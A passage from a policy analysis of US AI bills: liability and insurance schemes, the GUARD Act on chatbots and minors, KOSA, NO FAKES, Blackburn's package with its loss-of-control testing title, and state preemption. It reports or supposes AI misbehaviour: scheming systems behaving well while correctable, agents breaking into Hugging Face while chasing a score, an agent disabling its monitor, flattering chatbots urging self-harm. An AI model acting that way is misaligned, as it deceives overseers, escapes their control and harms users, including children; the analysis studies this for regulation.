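The most obvious obstacle is the size of the award, which would be 190 times the actual damage. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages would satisfy the Constitution. With a multiple of nine, the award in the example would be $0.9 billion. The precaution would then save the company about $0.5 billion a year in all, and the company would again refuse to pay for it. A statute that clearly authorised larger awards would give companies fair notice, which might persuade courts to allow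 more, but Congress can't override a constitutional limit.

The calculation also requires an estimate of the chance of the disaster. Experts disagree about this by a factor of a hundred or more, and a jury would have to choose a number after hearing from both sides' witnesses. A supporter of Weil's plan could reply that the present system treats uncompensable risks as zero by charging nothing for them, and that a rough estimate would probably be closer to the truth.

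A deeper problem is that a catastrophe may come without a smaller accident first. Weil's approach depends on failures serious enough to reach a court, mild enough to leave the defendant solvent, and similar enough to the feared catastrophe that preventing one helps prevent the other. The Hugging Face intrusion arguably qualifies. But a scheming system might behave well for as long as people could still correct it, in which case its developer would have a clean record until the disaster.

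Compulsory insurance would give the company a reason to take precautions before any accident. If the law required $500 billion of cover, a fair premium, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, would be 1% of that, or $5 billion a year. The precaution would cut the premium to $2.5 billion, saving the company more than the precaution costs. The insurer would also have a financial reason to inspect the company's safeguards and find problems early.

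Insurers would probably not sell this insurance, because they set prices from past losses and there is no record of trillion-dollar AI accidents. If no policy were available, a strict requirement would effectively ban the system. Some advocates would welcome that because they think a company should not impose a risk that nobody will insure. Critics would say that it lets cautious underwriters make decisions about a major technology. A lower requirement would avoid the ban, but below $400 billion of cover, the savings on premiums in this example would be less than the cost of the precaution.

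Hawley's bills contain only parts of this plan. The AI LEAD Act neither mentions punitive damages nor requires insurance, and it lets individuals recover "damages, restitution, or other compensation". The data bill allows punitive damages without requiring malice or recklessness. If both became law as written, a novelist could seek punitive damages from a company that trained a model on her book, while the family of someone killed by a defective AI system would have no express right to them under the liability bill. Blackburn's later draft package would give developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, but a company that breached this duty could still lose no more than its assets.

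## Bills on minors and content

Hawley and Blumenthal's Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue (GUARD) Act addresses the kind of deaths linked to chatbots that the AI LEAD Act's findings cite. It would keep some chatbots away from children and fine companies whose chatbots have sexual conversations with minors or push them to hurt themselves. Hawley introduced the bill on 28 October 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee rewrote much of it six months later.

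Two other bills overlap with it. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) concerns the design of online platforms, and the NO FAKES Act concerns digital copies of people's voices and faces. Blackburn later drew on these bills for her draft package.

### What the GUARD Act would require

As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3062* (2025) covers any chatbot that accepts open-ended input and gives answers its developer has not fully determined in advance. It exempts programs that can respond only on a narrow subject. An airline's booking assistant would be exempt only if it couldn't discuss other subjects.

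An AI companion is a chatbot that gives human-like responses and whose design encourages users to treat it as a friend, partner or therapist. The bill bans companions for everyone under 18, even with a parent's consent.

To enforce the ban, companies would have to check the age of every chatbot user, and a tick box or a typed birth date would not be enough. On the day the law took effect, they would have to freeze all existing accounts until the holders proved their age.

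Chatbots would have to tell users that they are machines, at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes after that. They could not claim to be human or pose as a licensed professional such as a doctor, lawyer or therapist.

The bill also creates two criminal offences, one about sexual conduct and the other about self-harm and violence. A company commits an offence only if it knows what its chatbot is doing or recklessly disregards it.

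### What the committee changed

On 30 April 2026, the committee replaced the bill's entire text with a manager's amendment, a package of changes that a bill's sponsor prepares for a markup. Hawley had filed it as the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The committee's official print, the *GUARD Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), contains both the old and new text.

| | Introduced, October 2025 | Reported, May 2026 |
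|---|---|---|
| AI companion | A chatbot whose design encourages simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy | A chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, and that shows lasting affection, engages with users' emotional disclosures, or presents a lasting character |
| Ban for under-18s | Yes | Yes |
| Who must prove their age | Users of any chatbot | Users of AI companions |
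| Proof of age | Government ID or another reliable method | Also bank, device or app store records that derive from verified ID |
| Reminder that the chatbot is a machine | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start |
| Sexual offence | Designing, developing or offering a chatbot that risks drawing minors into sexual conduct | Making publicly available a chatbot that engages minors in such conduct or gives them such material |
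| Self-harm offence | Designing, developing or offering a chatbot that encourages suicide, self-injury or imminent violence | Making publicly available a chatbot that solicits, induces or coerces minors to do these things or commit homicide |
| Maximum penalty | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Attorney General's powers | Subpoenas and any necessary regulations | Regulations within the Act's scope only; no subpoena clause |

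For most adults, the biggest change is that they could use an ordinary assistant without identifying themselves. Some reporters missed this, and the Fulcrum's *Senate Committee advances bill banning AI companions for children* (2026) still says that all chatbots would have to verify users' ages.

The offences also became narrower. According to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026), the earlier draft would have made it a crime to offer a chatbot that posed a risk of sexual conversations with minors, whereas the reported text applies only if the chatbot has such conversations. The self-harm offence, which includes urging someone to commit suicide, originally protected people of any age but no longer covers adults.

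The definition of a companion now depends mainly on how the chatbot behaves and no longer refers to its design. A general-purpose assistant that began to profess love for its users might therefore meet the definition, even if its developer never intended it to.

The higher fines may matter less than they appear to. Neither offence carries a prison term, and $250,000 is trivial for a large AI company unless a court counts many violations. The clause on counting them is circular, since it provides that each violation "shall be considered a separate violation". Suppose a companion app lets in 10,000 minors without checking their ages. If each of them counts, the maximum civil penalty is

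10,000 × $250,000 = $2.5 billion.

If the missing age check counts once, the maximum is $250,000.

Another new clause stops the Attorney General from writing rules on "the development, deployment, or general operation of artificial intelligence systems" beyond the Act's own obligations and offences. The original text let the Attorney General issue any regulations necessary to carry out the Act. That power would have been a weak basis for rules about AI training, and the amendment rules them out.

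### The vote and the families' accounts

The committee approved the amended bill by 22 votes to 0. Two of the senators who voted for it still wanted changes. Alex Padilla, Democrat of California, worried about the security of the data companies would collect to check ages. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, thought a total ban might keep children from useful products, and gave the example of a school in Texas that teaches with AI.

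The bill had five co-sponsors when it was introduced and 19 by the time it reached the Senate calendar on 11 May. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced a House companion on the day of the committee vote. Hinduja (2026), in *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That*, notes that the House bill still follows the original, broader Senate text. Before either version could become law, the two chambers would therefore have to settle whether every chatbot user must prove their age.

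Parents who blame chatbots for their children's deaths or injuries attended the markup. Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act* summarises three families' accounts:

- Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell, died by suicide in 2024. She alleges that chatbots groomed him sexually, that one falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist, and that it encouraged him to "come home" to it when he described suicidal thoughts.
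- Mathew and Maria Raine's 16-year-old son, Adam, died after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that it became a "suicide coach" and discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led them to intervene.
- Mandi Furniss said that her teenager became paranoid and homicidal after using chatbots. According to her, they suggested that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time.

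OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026) reports that Character.AI, whose chatbot Sewell used, agreed to settle with his family. In 2025, the company removed open-ended chat for users under 18.

### Privacy, speech and the sponsors' replies

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposed both versions. It objected that the introduced bill could require people to identify themselves before using almost any chatbot, including a search engine's assistant. Repeated checks would force companies either to keep sensitive records or to collect them again, and hackers have often broken into services that hold such records. The rules would also end anonymity for people who need it, such as dissidents and survivors of abuse.

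After the amendment, EFF accepted that the bill was narrower but kept most of its objections. It said age checks for AI companions would still depend on a person's real identity, and that millions of Americans lack a current ID or an account with a major bank. It also gave the example of a deployed soldier who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child. The bill would bar the child from using it even if the parent approved.

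EFF also argues that the new definition is unclear in borderline cases, because a customer service bot that sympathises with an upset customer might count as a companion. This seems unlikely for a short exchange about a lost parcel, since the chatbot must also simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. But "emotional interaction" is vague, and a cautious company might block teenagers rather than argue about what it means. EFF overstates the states' powers when it writes that federal and state officials could both enforce the fines, since state attorneys general could only seek injunctions.

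Industry groups made similar points more aggressively. NetChoice (2026), a trade association, wrote to the committee a week before the markup that the bill would create a "honeypot" of personal data for criminals. It also argued that the ban would violate the First Amendment, citing *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court allowed age checks for pornography in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), but NetChoice pointed out that the ruling was narrow and concerned material that minors have no right to see.

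*The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, objects that a single age limit ignores the difference between 13- and 16-year-olds. ITIF would prefer better parental controls and more information about what AI companions discuss with children. It also criticizes the bill for leaving differing state laws in place. Both versions of the bill do so if those laws protect users at least as well as the bill does.

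Much of the sponsors' response focused on the companies' motives. Blumenthal warned colleagues at the markup to expect "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" and a lot of talk about the First Amendment. Hawley said that no amount of profit could justify the harm to children. This response doesn't address the objections of EFF, which is not an AI company, or of adults who have no ID.

Hawley's reply on parental choice is better. He told Fox News that the families at the markup were "all engaged parents", so supervision at home had not been enough. If that is right, giving parents more controls may not help much, especially if a chatbot encourages a child to hide the conversations. The amendment also addresses part of the privacy objection by limiting age checks to companions and letting users rely on a check their phone or app store has already done.

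The speech objection is harder to assess because courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. At an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the judge was not prepared to treat such output as speech. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute told The Fulcrum that AI companies have a weaker claim to protection than social media companies did. The offences are probably easier to defend than the ban on companions, which would cover much harmless conversation. The committee added a clause that would preserve the rest of the Act if a court struck down part of it.

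### KOSA, NO FAKES and the rival bills

KOSA would require online platforms to design features with reasonable care to prevent certain harms to users under 17. According to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*, these harms include suicidal behaviour, sexual exploitation and compulsive use. The bill's sponsors wrote it with social networks, games and messaging apps in mind. A companion chatbot inside a social network could therefore fall under the duty, but a standalone app might not, because its users don't share anything with each other.

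Where KOSA applies to AI, it is a minors provision. It also has an element of misconduct, because the platform must have failed to take care. It could discourage a company from tuning a chatbot to keep teenagers talking all night, but that is a design choice rather than a failure of control. In June 2026, the House passed a version without the duty of care as part of the KIDS Act, a package that also bars chatbots from claiming to be licensed professionals.

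The NO FAKES Act, which Blackburn sponsors with the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons, would give people a right to control realistic digital replicas of their voice and likeness. A singer could sue someone who released a fake recording of her, or a company whose product was made mainly to produce such fakes. This is a content provision rather than a loss-of-control provision, because the AI in these cases usually does what its user wants.

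Both bills met objections on 30 September 2026. Senator Rand Paul, Republican of Kentucky, blocked an attempt to pass KOSA by unanimous consent because he thought its duty of care would lead platforms to remove lawful speech. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Cruz blocked a Blackburn bill that would let people sue over AI deepfakes, a description that fits the NO FAKES Act.

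Several other bills compete with the GUARD Act. One is the CHATBOT Act, from Cruz and Brian Schatz (D-Hawaii), which relies on parental controls instead of a ban. The Commerce Committee approved it in August 2026, along with bills on minors' data and AI toys, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026). Senators John Curtis (R-Utah) and Adam Schiff (D-California) have proposed the SAFE KIDS Act, and Senators Andy Kim (D-New Jersey) and Jon Husted (R-Ohio) have proposed a bill on companions.

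### Is a chatbot that urges self-harm misaligned?

An advocate worried about loss of control might still welcome the GUARD Act, reasoning that a chatbot urging a child towards suicide is already misaligned. On that view, the bill would regulate a form of misalignment without calling it that.

The argument is fairly strong as a description of the technology. No company wants its product to encourage a customer's death, which would at the least expose it to lawsuits. A plausible explanation is that developers reward chatbots for responses that users like, which may teach them to agree with people even when agreement is dangerous. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and it partly blamed a new training signal based on users' ratings. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also seem to have pursued a score at the expense of what their developers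 wanted.

On responsibility, Hinduja writes that child safety rules have traditionally dealt with one person who harms another through a platform, but with a general-purpose chatbot "there is no other person behind the harm". In a survey by Hinduja and Justin Patchin, nearly half of the teenagers who used conversational chatbots reported at least one harmful experience, such as manipulation, dishonesty or the promotion of self-harm. The survey also counted misinformation, which may be an ordinary error, as a harmful experience, so the figure doesn't measure how often chatbots are misaligned.

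Some of the behaviour may be closer to what companies intend. A companion app makes money when users become attached to it, so a chatbot that tells a lonely teenager it loves him could be working as designed. Hawley takes roughly this view. He told Fox News that the companies "know very well that this is going on". If he is right about the attachment, the chatbot's goals are bad for the child but match the company's. Encouraging suicide is more likely to be misalignment, although it might also happen because the model continues a role-play without detecting that the danger is real.

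A developer may still be able to stop a misaligned chatbot. Character.AI, for example, changed its product to end open-ended chat for minors. Nothing in the families' accounts suggests that a chatbot resisted correction or hid its abilities from its developer. The Risk Evaluation Act defines a loss-of-control scenario so broadly that it might still cover a chatbot that broke its developer's rules about self-harm, but it would equally cover a calendar assistant that books meetings of the wrong length.

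The legal text is the bigger problem for the argument. Under the reported version of the GUARD Act, a company can commit an offence even if its chatbot is perfectly obedient, and serious misalignment may not be an offence by itself.

| Case | Did the system depart from its developer's intent? | Offence in the reported bill? |
|---|---|---|
| A company builds a chatbot for sexual conversation and knowingly lets minors use it | No | Yes |
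| An assistant breaks its instructions and urges a 15-year-old to self-injury, and the company has ignored many complaints about this | Yes | Probably |
| The same assistant does this for the first time, after careful testing | Yes | No |
| The same assistant urges an adult to self-injury | Yes | No |
| An agent switches off the software that monitors it | Yes | No |

Under the sorting rule, the offences count as content provisions and minors provisions. They also count as misconduct provisions, because the company must have known about the behaviour or been reckless. None of the offences depends on whether the system departed from what its developer intended.

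The rule against chatbots that claim to be human comes closer to the advocates' concern. It applies to users of any age, and the civil penalty does not depend on what the company knew. Companies must program their chatbots "to ensure" that they don't make this claim, so a developer might owe a penalty even if it had trained its model to be honest. But the rule is a content provision, because it depends on one statement, and it applies equally to a company that scripts the lie. It also protects users, not developers, from deception, so it does not address scheming.

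The bill might indirectly reduce the risk of loss of control. A developer that has to stop its chatbot from encouraging self-harm may learn how to make models follow instructions more reliably, and some of that work could carry over to agents. But a company could also comply by filtering the chatbot's output or checking ages more carefully, and neither would change the model's goals.

### A frontier developer without chatbot users

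The GUARD Act, as reported by the committee, would not bind a laboratory that trains an extremely capable model, uses it only for its own research, and has no customers. The bill's duties apply to companies that make a chatbot publicly available to consumers, and its offences also require public availability. The introduced text might have covered the laboratory if its model were a chatbot that encouraged suicide, because it applied to anyone who designed or developed one, but the committee removed the references to designing and developing.

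KOSA would not apply either, since the laboratory runs no platform for minors. The NO FAKES Act would apply only if the laboratory released replicas of real people or a tool for making them. If the laboratory started selling its model to other businesses, those that built companions for the public would have to check their users' ages.

The GUARD Act would give OpenAI duties for ChatGPT, which has millions of users, but none for the research model behind the Hugging Face intrusion. Hawley does not seem to have expected the act to cover such a model. At his September 2026 hearing, MeriTalk reports, he spoke of agents that crash a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank, and he offered the AI Agent Accountability Act in response.

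## Loss-of-control provisions packaged with child safety and preemption

Hawley introduced his bills on testing, liability, job losses and chatbots one at a time. Blackburn put versions of all four into a single proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, together with KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and new rules on copyright and data centres. She presented it as one federal rulebook to replace differing state laws. The proposal is the best available example of a loss-of-control provision inside a large package, although Blackburn wrote the package herself and other senators had not yet negotiated over it.

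### From the December outline to the March draft

In December 2025, Blackburn published a five-page outline, Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, which summarised 26 planned sections. The full text followed on 18 March 2026 and runs to 291 pages and 17 titles. Its official title in the U.S. Senate's draft text begins "The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance" and forms the acronym TRUMP AMERICA AI. Blackburn released the text as a discussion draft, inviting comments, and had not yet introduced it as a bill. It has blanks for the bill number and committee.

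Blackburn said Trump had asked her for the proposal, according to *Blackburn Releases Framework for AI Rulebook* (Mitchell, 2026). When Mitchell asked whether the White House supported the proposal, a spokesperson mentioned only "productive conversations with legislators". A source told Axios that Blackburn had worked on the draft with the White House and expected to keep negotiating (*Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda*, 2026).

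### What Blackburn copied from the Risk Evaluation Act

Title VI of the draft is the Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) with very few changes. Blackburn also endorsed that Act separately from the package by becoming a co-sponsor in March 2026.

| Clause | S. 2938 | Title VI of Blackburn's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 training operations, which only a new law can change | Same |
| Loss-of-control scenario | Seven-part definition | Same |
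| Scheming and superintelligence | Defined separately | Same |
| Ban on deployment | Applies until the developer cooperates with the Energy Department | Same |
| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | Same |
| Nationalisation | One of the options the department must develop if superintelligence seems likely | Same |
| End of the programme | Seven years after enactment | Same |
| Statement of purpose | Yes | None |
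| Start of developers' duties | On enactment | Apparently 180 days after enactment |

The draft omits the statement of purpose, but this matters little because the statement never mentioned loss of control. According to Congress Docket's summary, it says the programme should give Congress data for overseeing AI. The draft keeps the instruction to test for "adverse AI incidents", the one operative reference that gives the seven-part definition its effect.

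The change of date matters more. Under section 1703, everything in the package takes effect 180 days after enactment unless the text provides otherwise. Title VI sets its own deadlines for the Energy Department, which must open the programme within 90 days and send Congress a plan within 360. It sets no date for the developers. The natural reading is that the department would open its programme in the third month, but could not require anyone to take part until the sixth. That would leave

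360 − 180 = 180 days

for compulsory testing before the plan was due, instead of the 270 days that S. 2938 allows if the programme opens on its deadline. Blackburn probably did not intend this. It looks like a standard closing clause that nobody checked against the borrowed title, and a drafter could fix it in one line. It is also the kind of accident that merging bills tends to cause.

Title VI also keeps the original's weaknesses. A company could still use a model internally without telling anyone, and could still release a model that had schemed during its tests.

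### Duties that appeared in December and were gone by March

The December outline went further than the Risk Evaluation Act. Section 4 would have required large frontier developers to write and carry out protocols for managing catastrophic risk, publish transparency reports about their models, and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. The department would have set up an anonymous channel for developers and their employees to report critical safety incidents. Section 14 would have required companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) to send annual progress reports to a new Federal AI Safety Institute.

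These duties are hard to classify because the outline does not define catastrophic risk. Other bills use the term to include a model that evades its developer's control, and in that sense section 4 would be partly a loss-of-control provision. Section 4 might also have helped in the Hugging Face case. S. 2938 would not have required the OpenAI team that saw agents reaching the internet in late May to report it, but under the outline a worried employee could at least have told Homeland Security anonymously.

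The March draft has no title for any of these provisions. Its closest counterpart to the safety institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which Blackburn put in a subtitle on voluntary standards and testing. Readers could easily miss the change if they rely on the National Law Review, which describes the December version and lists catastrophic-risk protocols and reports to Homeland Security among the bill's main requirements.

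Blackburn also left out of Title VI the Section 4 clause that would have overridden state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The two changes make sense together, because it is harder to justify displacing state rules when no federal rule replaces them. California already requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Title VI does not expressly displace that law. An advocate worried about loss of control might therefore prefer the March version, even though it requires less of developers at the federal level.

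### How the rest of the package affects Title VI

The merger into Blackburn's draft considerably strengthened the job-reporting bill that Hawley introduced with Warner, the weakest of Hawley's four economic and liability bills, and left the testing programme about the same. The original job-reporting bill had no penalty and no right to sue. Under the draft, an employer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, and "any other person", as well as the Secretary of Labor, may bring a case. The draft also covers job changes due to AI "in whole or in part", whereas the original covered only those for which AI was a substantial reason.

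Title I of the draft requires reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm. The summary in *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) describes this as a duty on AI developers in general, but the draft's text applies only to chatbot developers and covers only harm to their users. Hugging Face was not a user of OpenAI's agents when they broke into its systems, so the duty would not have protected it. Title I is a misconduct provision and does little about a runaway agent that harms people who don't use it.

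The liability title, which is based on the AI LEAD Act, could help more. It treats a product as defective if it violates an applicable safety law, at least for the risks the law was meant to reduce. Suppose a company releases an advanced system without going through the Energy Department's programme, and the system disables its monitoring and damages a customer's network. The customer could argue that the testing title (Title VI) is such a safety law and that loss of control is one of the risks it addresses, so the court must treat the system as defective. The customer would still have to show that the defect caused the damage. The company would answer that Title VI regulates how developers cooperate with the government and sets no standard for the product itself. That is a serious argument, given how little the programme requires.

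The same title would let the court count the company's cooperation in its favour, although the court could still find a defect. A developer might then use the testing programme as a partial defence, even if it had ignored the department's recommendations. It is unclear how well this defence would work, but a judge would probably give more weight to the report on the model than to the developer's participation.

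### Eleven pages out of 291

Title VI begins near the top of page 98 and ends near the top of page 109, so it fills about 11 pages:

11 ÷ 291 ≈ 3.8%.

Much of that is about procedure or other dangers. The passages that define or directly mention loss of control, scheming or superintelligence come to roughly 75 lines, or three pages at 25 lines a page, which is about 1% of the draft. In the December outline, three of the 26 sections, or about 12%, dealt mainly with frontier models (the catastrophic-risk duties, the Energy Department programme and the progress reports). Sections vary in length, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable.

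The evaluation title's small share of the pages gives some idea of how much attention it would get from a busy senator, or from an aide with a weekend to read the whole draft. It doesn't measure legal force, because a one-page ban can matter more than fifty pages of grants and research programmes. The evaluation title contains one of the draft's heaviest penalties.

Blackburn's publicity gives loss of control even less attention. She organises the proposal around "four Cs" (children, creators, conservatives and communities). The December summary, *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), omits both the testing programme and the catastrophic-risk duties, although the outline released with it contains both. The March release lists the programme last of three items under "Protecting Communities", after reports on job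 losses and a plan to stop data centres from raising people's electricity bills.

That item describes a programme that would evaluate advanced systems and collect data on the likelihood of adverse incidents, "such as loss-of-control scenarios and weaponization by adversaries". It mentions loss of control but omits the duty to participate and the ban on release, so it reads like a description of a research project. The longer summary that accompanied the draft, the March *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, includes both. In the office's April article, *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, the paragraph on protecting communities covers only the energy and water costs of data centres.

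Press coverage mostly emphasized the same things as the publicity. Duball's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights* describes the draft as focusing mainly on children's online safety and copyright. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) leads with the duty of care and the end of legal protection for sites that host users' posts. Both are fair accounts of a 291-page text. They also suggest that a loss-of-control provision can enter a major bill almost unnoticed, which protects it from early opposition but leaves it with few defenders.

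### Supporters and critics of the draft

In April, Blackburn's office collected endorsements in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026), including one from Daniel Colson, who directs the AI Policy Network. He wrote that recent progress and investment had opened possible paths to superintelligence, and praised Blackburn for recognising an "urgent need" for the Energy Department to test the most advanced systems. He also singled out the collection of data on loss-of-control scenarios. Colson defines superintelligence as AI that drastically exceeds people in every respect, which is stricter than the draft's requirement that it match them in most.

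Colson's is the only one of the 23 statements in the release that mentions loss of control or superintelligence. Two other AI safety groups came fairly close. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the model evaluation provisions, and Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI praised Blackburn for engaging with AI's national security stakes. Americans for Responsible Innovation had backed S. 2938 partly because of loss of control, but Brad Carson's statement for the group was about families, workers and public trust. Ten of the statements came from groups representing songwriters, authors, film studios and other creative businesses, most of them interested in copyright or imitation.

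The office chose and edited these statements, and a short endorsement doesn't show everything a group cares about. Still, the statements suggest which groups would object if Title VI were removed. The bill would keep everything that the creative groups and most of the family groups praised.

Critics paid more attention to the nationalisation provision. Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) argues that the core of the draft would irreparably damage American technological leadership. Its opening paragraph cites as examples the rule that training on copyrighted work is not fair use and the instruction to the Energy Department to study nationalisation. The foundation describes the provision as a study, whereas Reason describes it as a power to seize companies. But readers can easily miss the condition that superintelligence must seem likely when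 the argument is about whether Congress should consider nationalising AI companies at all.

The clause that best shows how seriously the original sponsors took superintelligence is also the easiest to attack, so a negotiator who wanted to save the rest of Title VI might offer to delete it. Deleting it would have little practical effect, since Congress could ask for such a study at any time and the tests would continue. Deleting the deployment ban or the daily fine would weaken the programme far more, because developers could then ignore it.

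Packaging is supposed to protect an unpopular provision by attaching it to a popular one. This works only if the senators who dislike the provision can't remove it separately. Suppose 75 senators want the child-safety titles, and 45 of them also want the testing title. The other 30 would prefer the bill without it, and the remaining 25 senators oppose the whole bill. If the Senate must accept or reject the whole package, the sponsors need 60 votes and can get them by persuading 15 of the 30 to accept the testing title. But if someone can offer an amendment to delete that title, up to 55 senators (the 30 plus the 25) might vote for it, removing the title before the final vote. The 25 might also vote to keep the title, hoping it will defeat the bill. Whether such a provision survives therefore depends heavily on who controls the amendments, usually the committee chair and the majority leader.

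### Utah's HB 286

In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, sponsored HB 286, which combined similar provisions on a much smaller scale. It would have required developers of frontier models to publish and follow public safety plans, explaining how they assess and reduce the most serious risks, and child-protection plans for minors who use their chatbots. It would also have required them to report safety incidents and given legal protection to employees who raised concerns.

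Under the sorting rule, the child-protection plans are a minors provision. The public safety plans are harder to place because a plan for catastrophic risks would normally deal with both loss of control and users who want help making weapons. They therefore count as partly loss of control and partly residual. Both kinds of plan require a developer to write down what it will do and then do it. This requirement is lighter than the testing in S. 2938 because no official would examine a model, but it would apply to a developer's conduct before release if the plan covered internal use.

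In a letter dated 12 February 2026, the White House told Utah legislators that it was categorically opposed to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill later died in the state Senate. The letter may not have been decisive, because Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days a year and many bills run out of time. But a Republican legislature had reason to hesitate over a bill that a Republican president opposed, and the letter gave wavering senators an excuse not to support it.

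Fiefia's combination of child-safety and frontier provisions had seemed well designed for a conservative state. Two months earlier, Trump had signed an executive order directing his advisers to exempt child-safety laws from a plan to override state AI laws. If the White House had objected only to the frontier provisions, it could have asked Fiefia to drop them and keep the child-protection plans. Instead, it called the bill unfixable, which ruled that out. The child-safety provisions did not protect the frontier provisions, and children in Utah lost whatever benefit the plans would have brought.

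This is only one bill. The administration may also have objected to the child-protection plans, which put duties on developers too. Or it may have wanted to discourage other states from copying the frontier rules, which a quiet amendment would not have done. Either way, supporters of frontier rules can't assume that pairing them with popular child-safety measures will make an opponent more willing to compromise.

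### Child safety and the moratorium of 2025

The same question comes up with preemption, since a federal law can displace one kind of state rule and leave the other alone. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years, with no special exception for children. States could still have used ordinary criminal law against someone who exploited a child with AI, but the bill would probably have suspended any law written specifically for companion chatbots, along with any law on frontier models.

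Blackburn was among the Republicans who objected. The Senate turned the ban into a condition on new federal funding for broadband and AI, so a state that declined the money could keep enforcing its laws. In late June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a weaker version that would have lasted five years. It exempted state laws on child safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness, but only if those laws did not place an undue or disproportionate burden on AI. Opponents argued that companies would use that wording to challenge the laws the exemption was supposed to protect. Blackburn soon withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, later credited her with leading the fight against what he called "AI amnesty".

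The compromise contained no exception for frontier safety, partly because no state yet had a major frontier safety law in force. The exceptions also reflected what Blackburn and her allies had been defending, mostly children and musicians. If the compromise had become law, California would have had to choose between the new federal money and enforcing the frontier law it passed that September.

AIP's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act of 2025* (2025) describes a September 2025 House bill that quickly revived the idea, proposing a temporary moratorium on certain state laws restricting AI models and systems. The bill had no co-sponsors when AIP recorded it.

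### The executive order and the White House framework

Trump signed his executive order on 11 December 2025. A president can't override state law by himself, so the order created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed two of Trump's advisers to prepare a recommendation for Congress on a national AI law, according to Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*.

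The order instructed the advisers not to recommend preempting lawful state rules on child safety, data centres or states' own use of AI. It made no such exception for frontier safety. The exceptions cover only the recommendation to Congress, so the task force could in principle still sue over a child-safety law. The order also never promised that the White House would support state child-safety bills, which may help explain the letter to Utah.

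The advisers' recommendation, the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, appeared on 20 March 2026, two days after Blackburn's draft. Latham & Watkins describe it as a non-binding "wish list". It would let states enforce general laws that protect children but stop them from regulating AI development, on the ground that development is an interstate matter with consequences for foreign policy and national security. States therefore could not regulate how a company trains or tests a frontier model.

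The exception for children is narrower here than it sounds. A general law against child sexual abuse material, which applies whether a person or a machine made the image, would remain in force. The framework's support is much less clear for a law specific to AI, such as one that bars companion chatbots from befriending 15-year-olds.

The law firm Alston & Bird points to copyright, developer liability and the repeal of Section 230 as notable differences between Blackburn's draft and the framework. It does not list the testing programme, although compulsory testing fits awkwardly with a framework meant to keep the burden on developers low.

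The draft would preempt less state law than its publicity suggests. Blackburn promises "one federal rulebook", and Latham & Watkins list the displacement of state law among the draft's effects. But the chatbot title preserves any state law that protects users at least as well as the federal rules, and section 1701 preserves every generally applicable law that may address AI. Section 1701 would not protect a state law aimed at frontier developers, because such a law is not generally applicable. That law would still stand unless it conflicted with the federal programme, because Title VI does not make the field exclusively federal.

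### The FRONTIER Act's savings clause

The clearest treatment of the two kinds of rule is a House discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026. Its first title deals with frontier models, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Obernolte's office. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that the draft would override some state laws, and that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. Steinhauser, who had praised Blackburn's draft, attacked the preemption, telling Roll Call that states had already done far more than the proposal on "child safety and consumer protections". His organisation works on AI safety more broadly, but he chose the examples most likely to persuade Congress.

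Obernolte's next text answered the part about children. In U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), section 9 would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in any of the following areas:

- disclosure about how a developer identifies, tests for and reduces catastrophic risks;
- audits and other outside checks on that work; and
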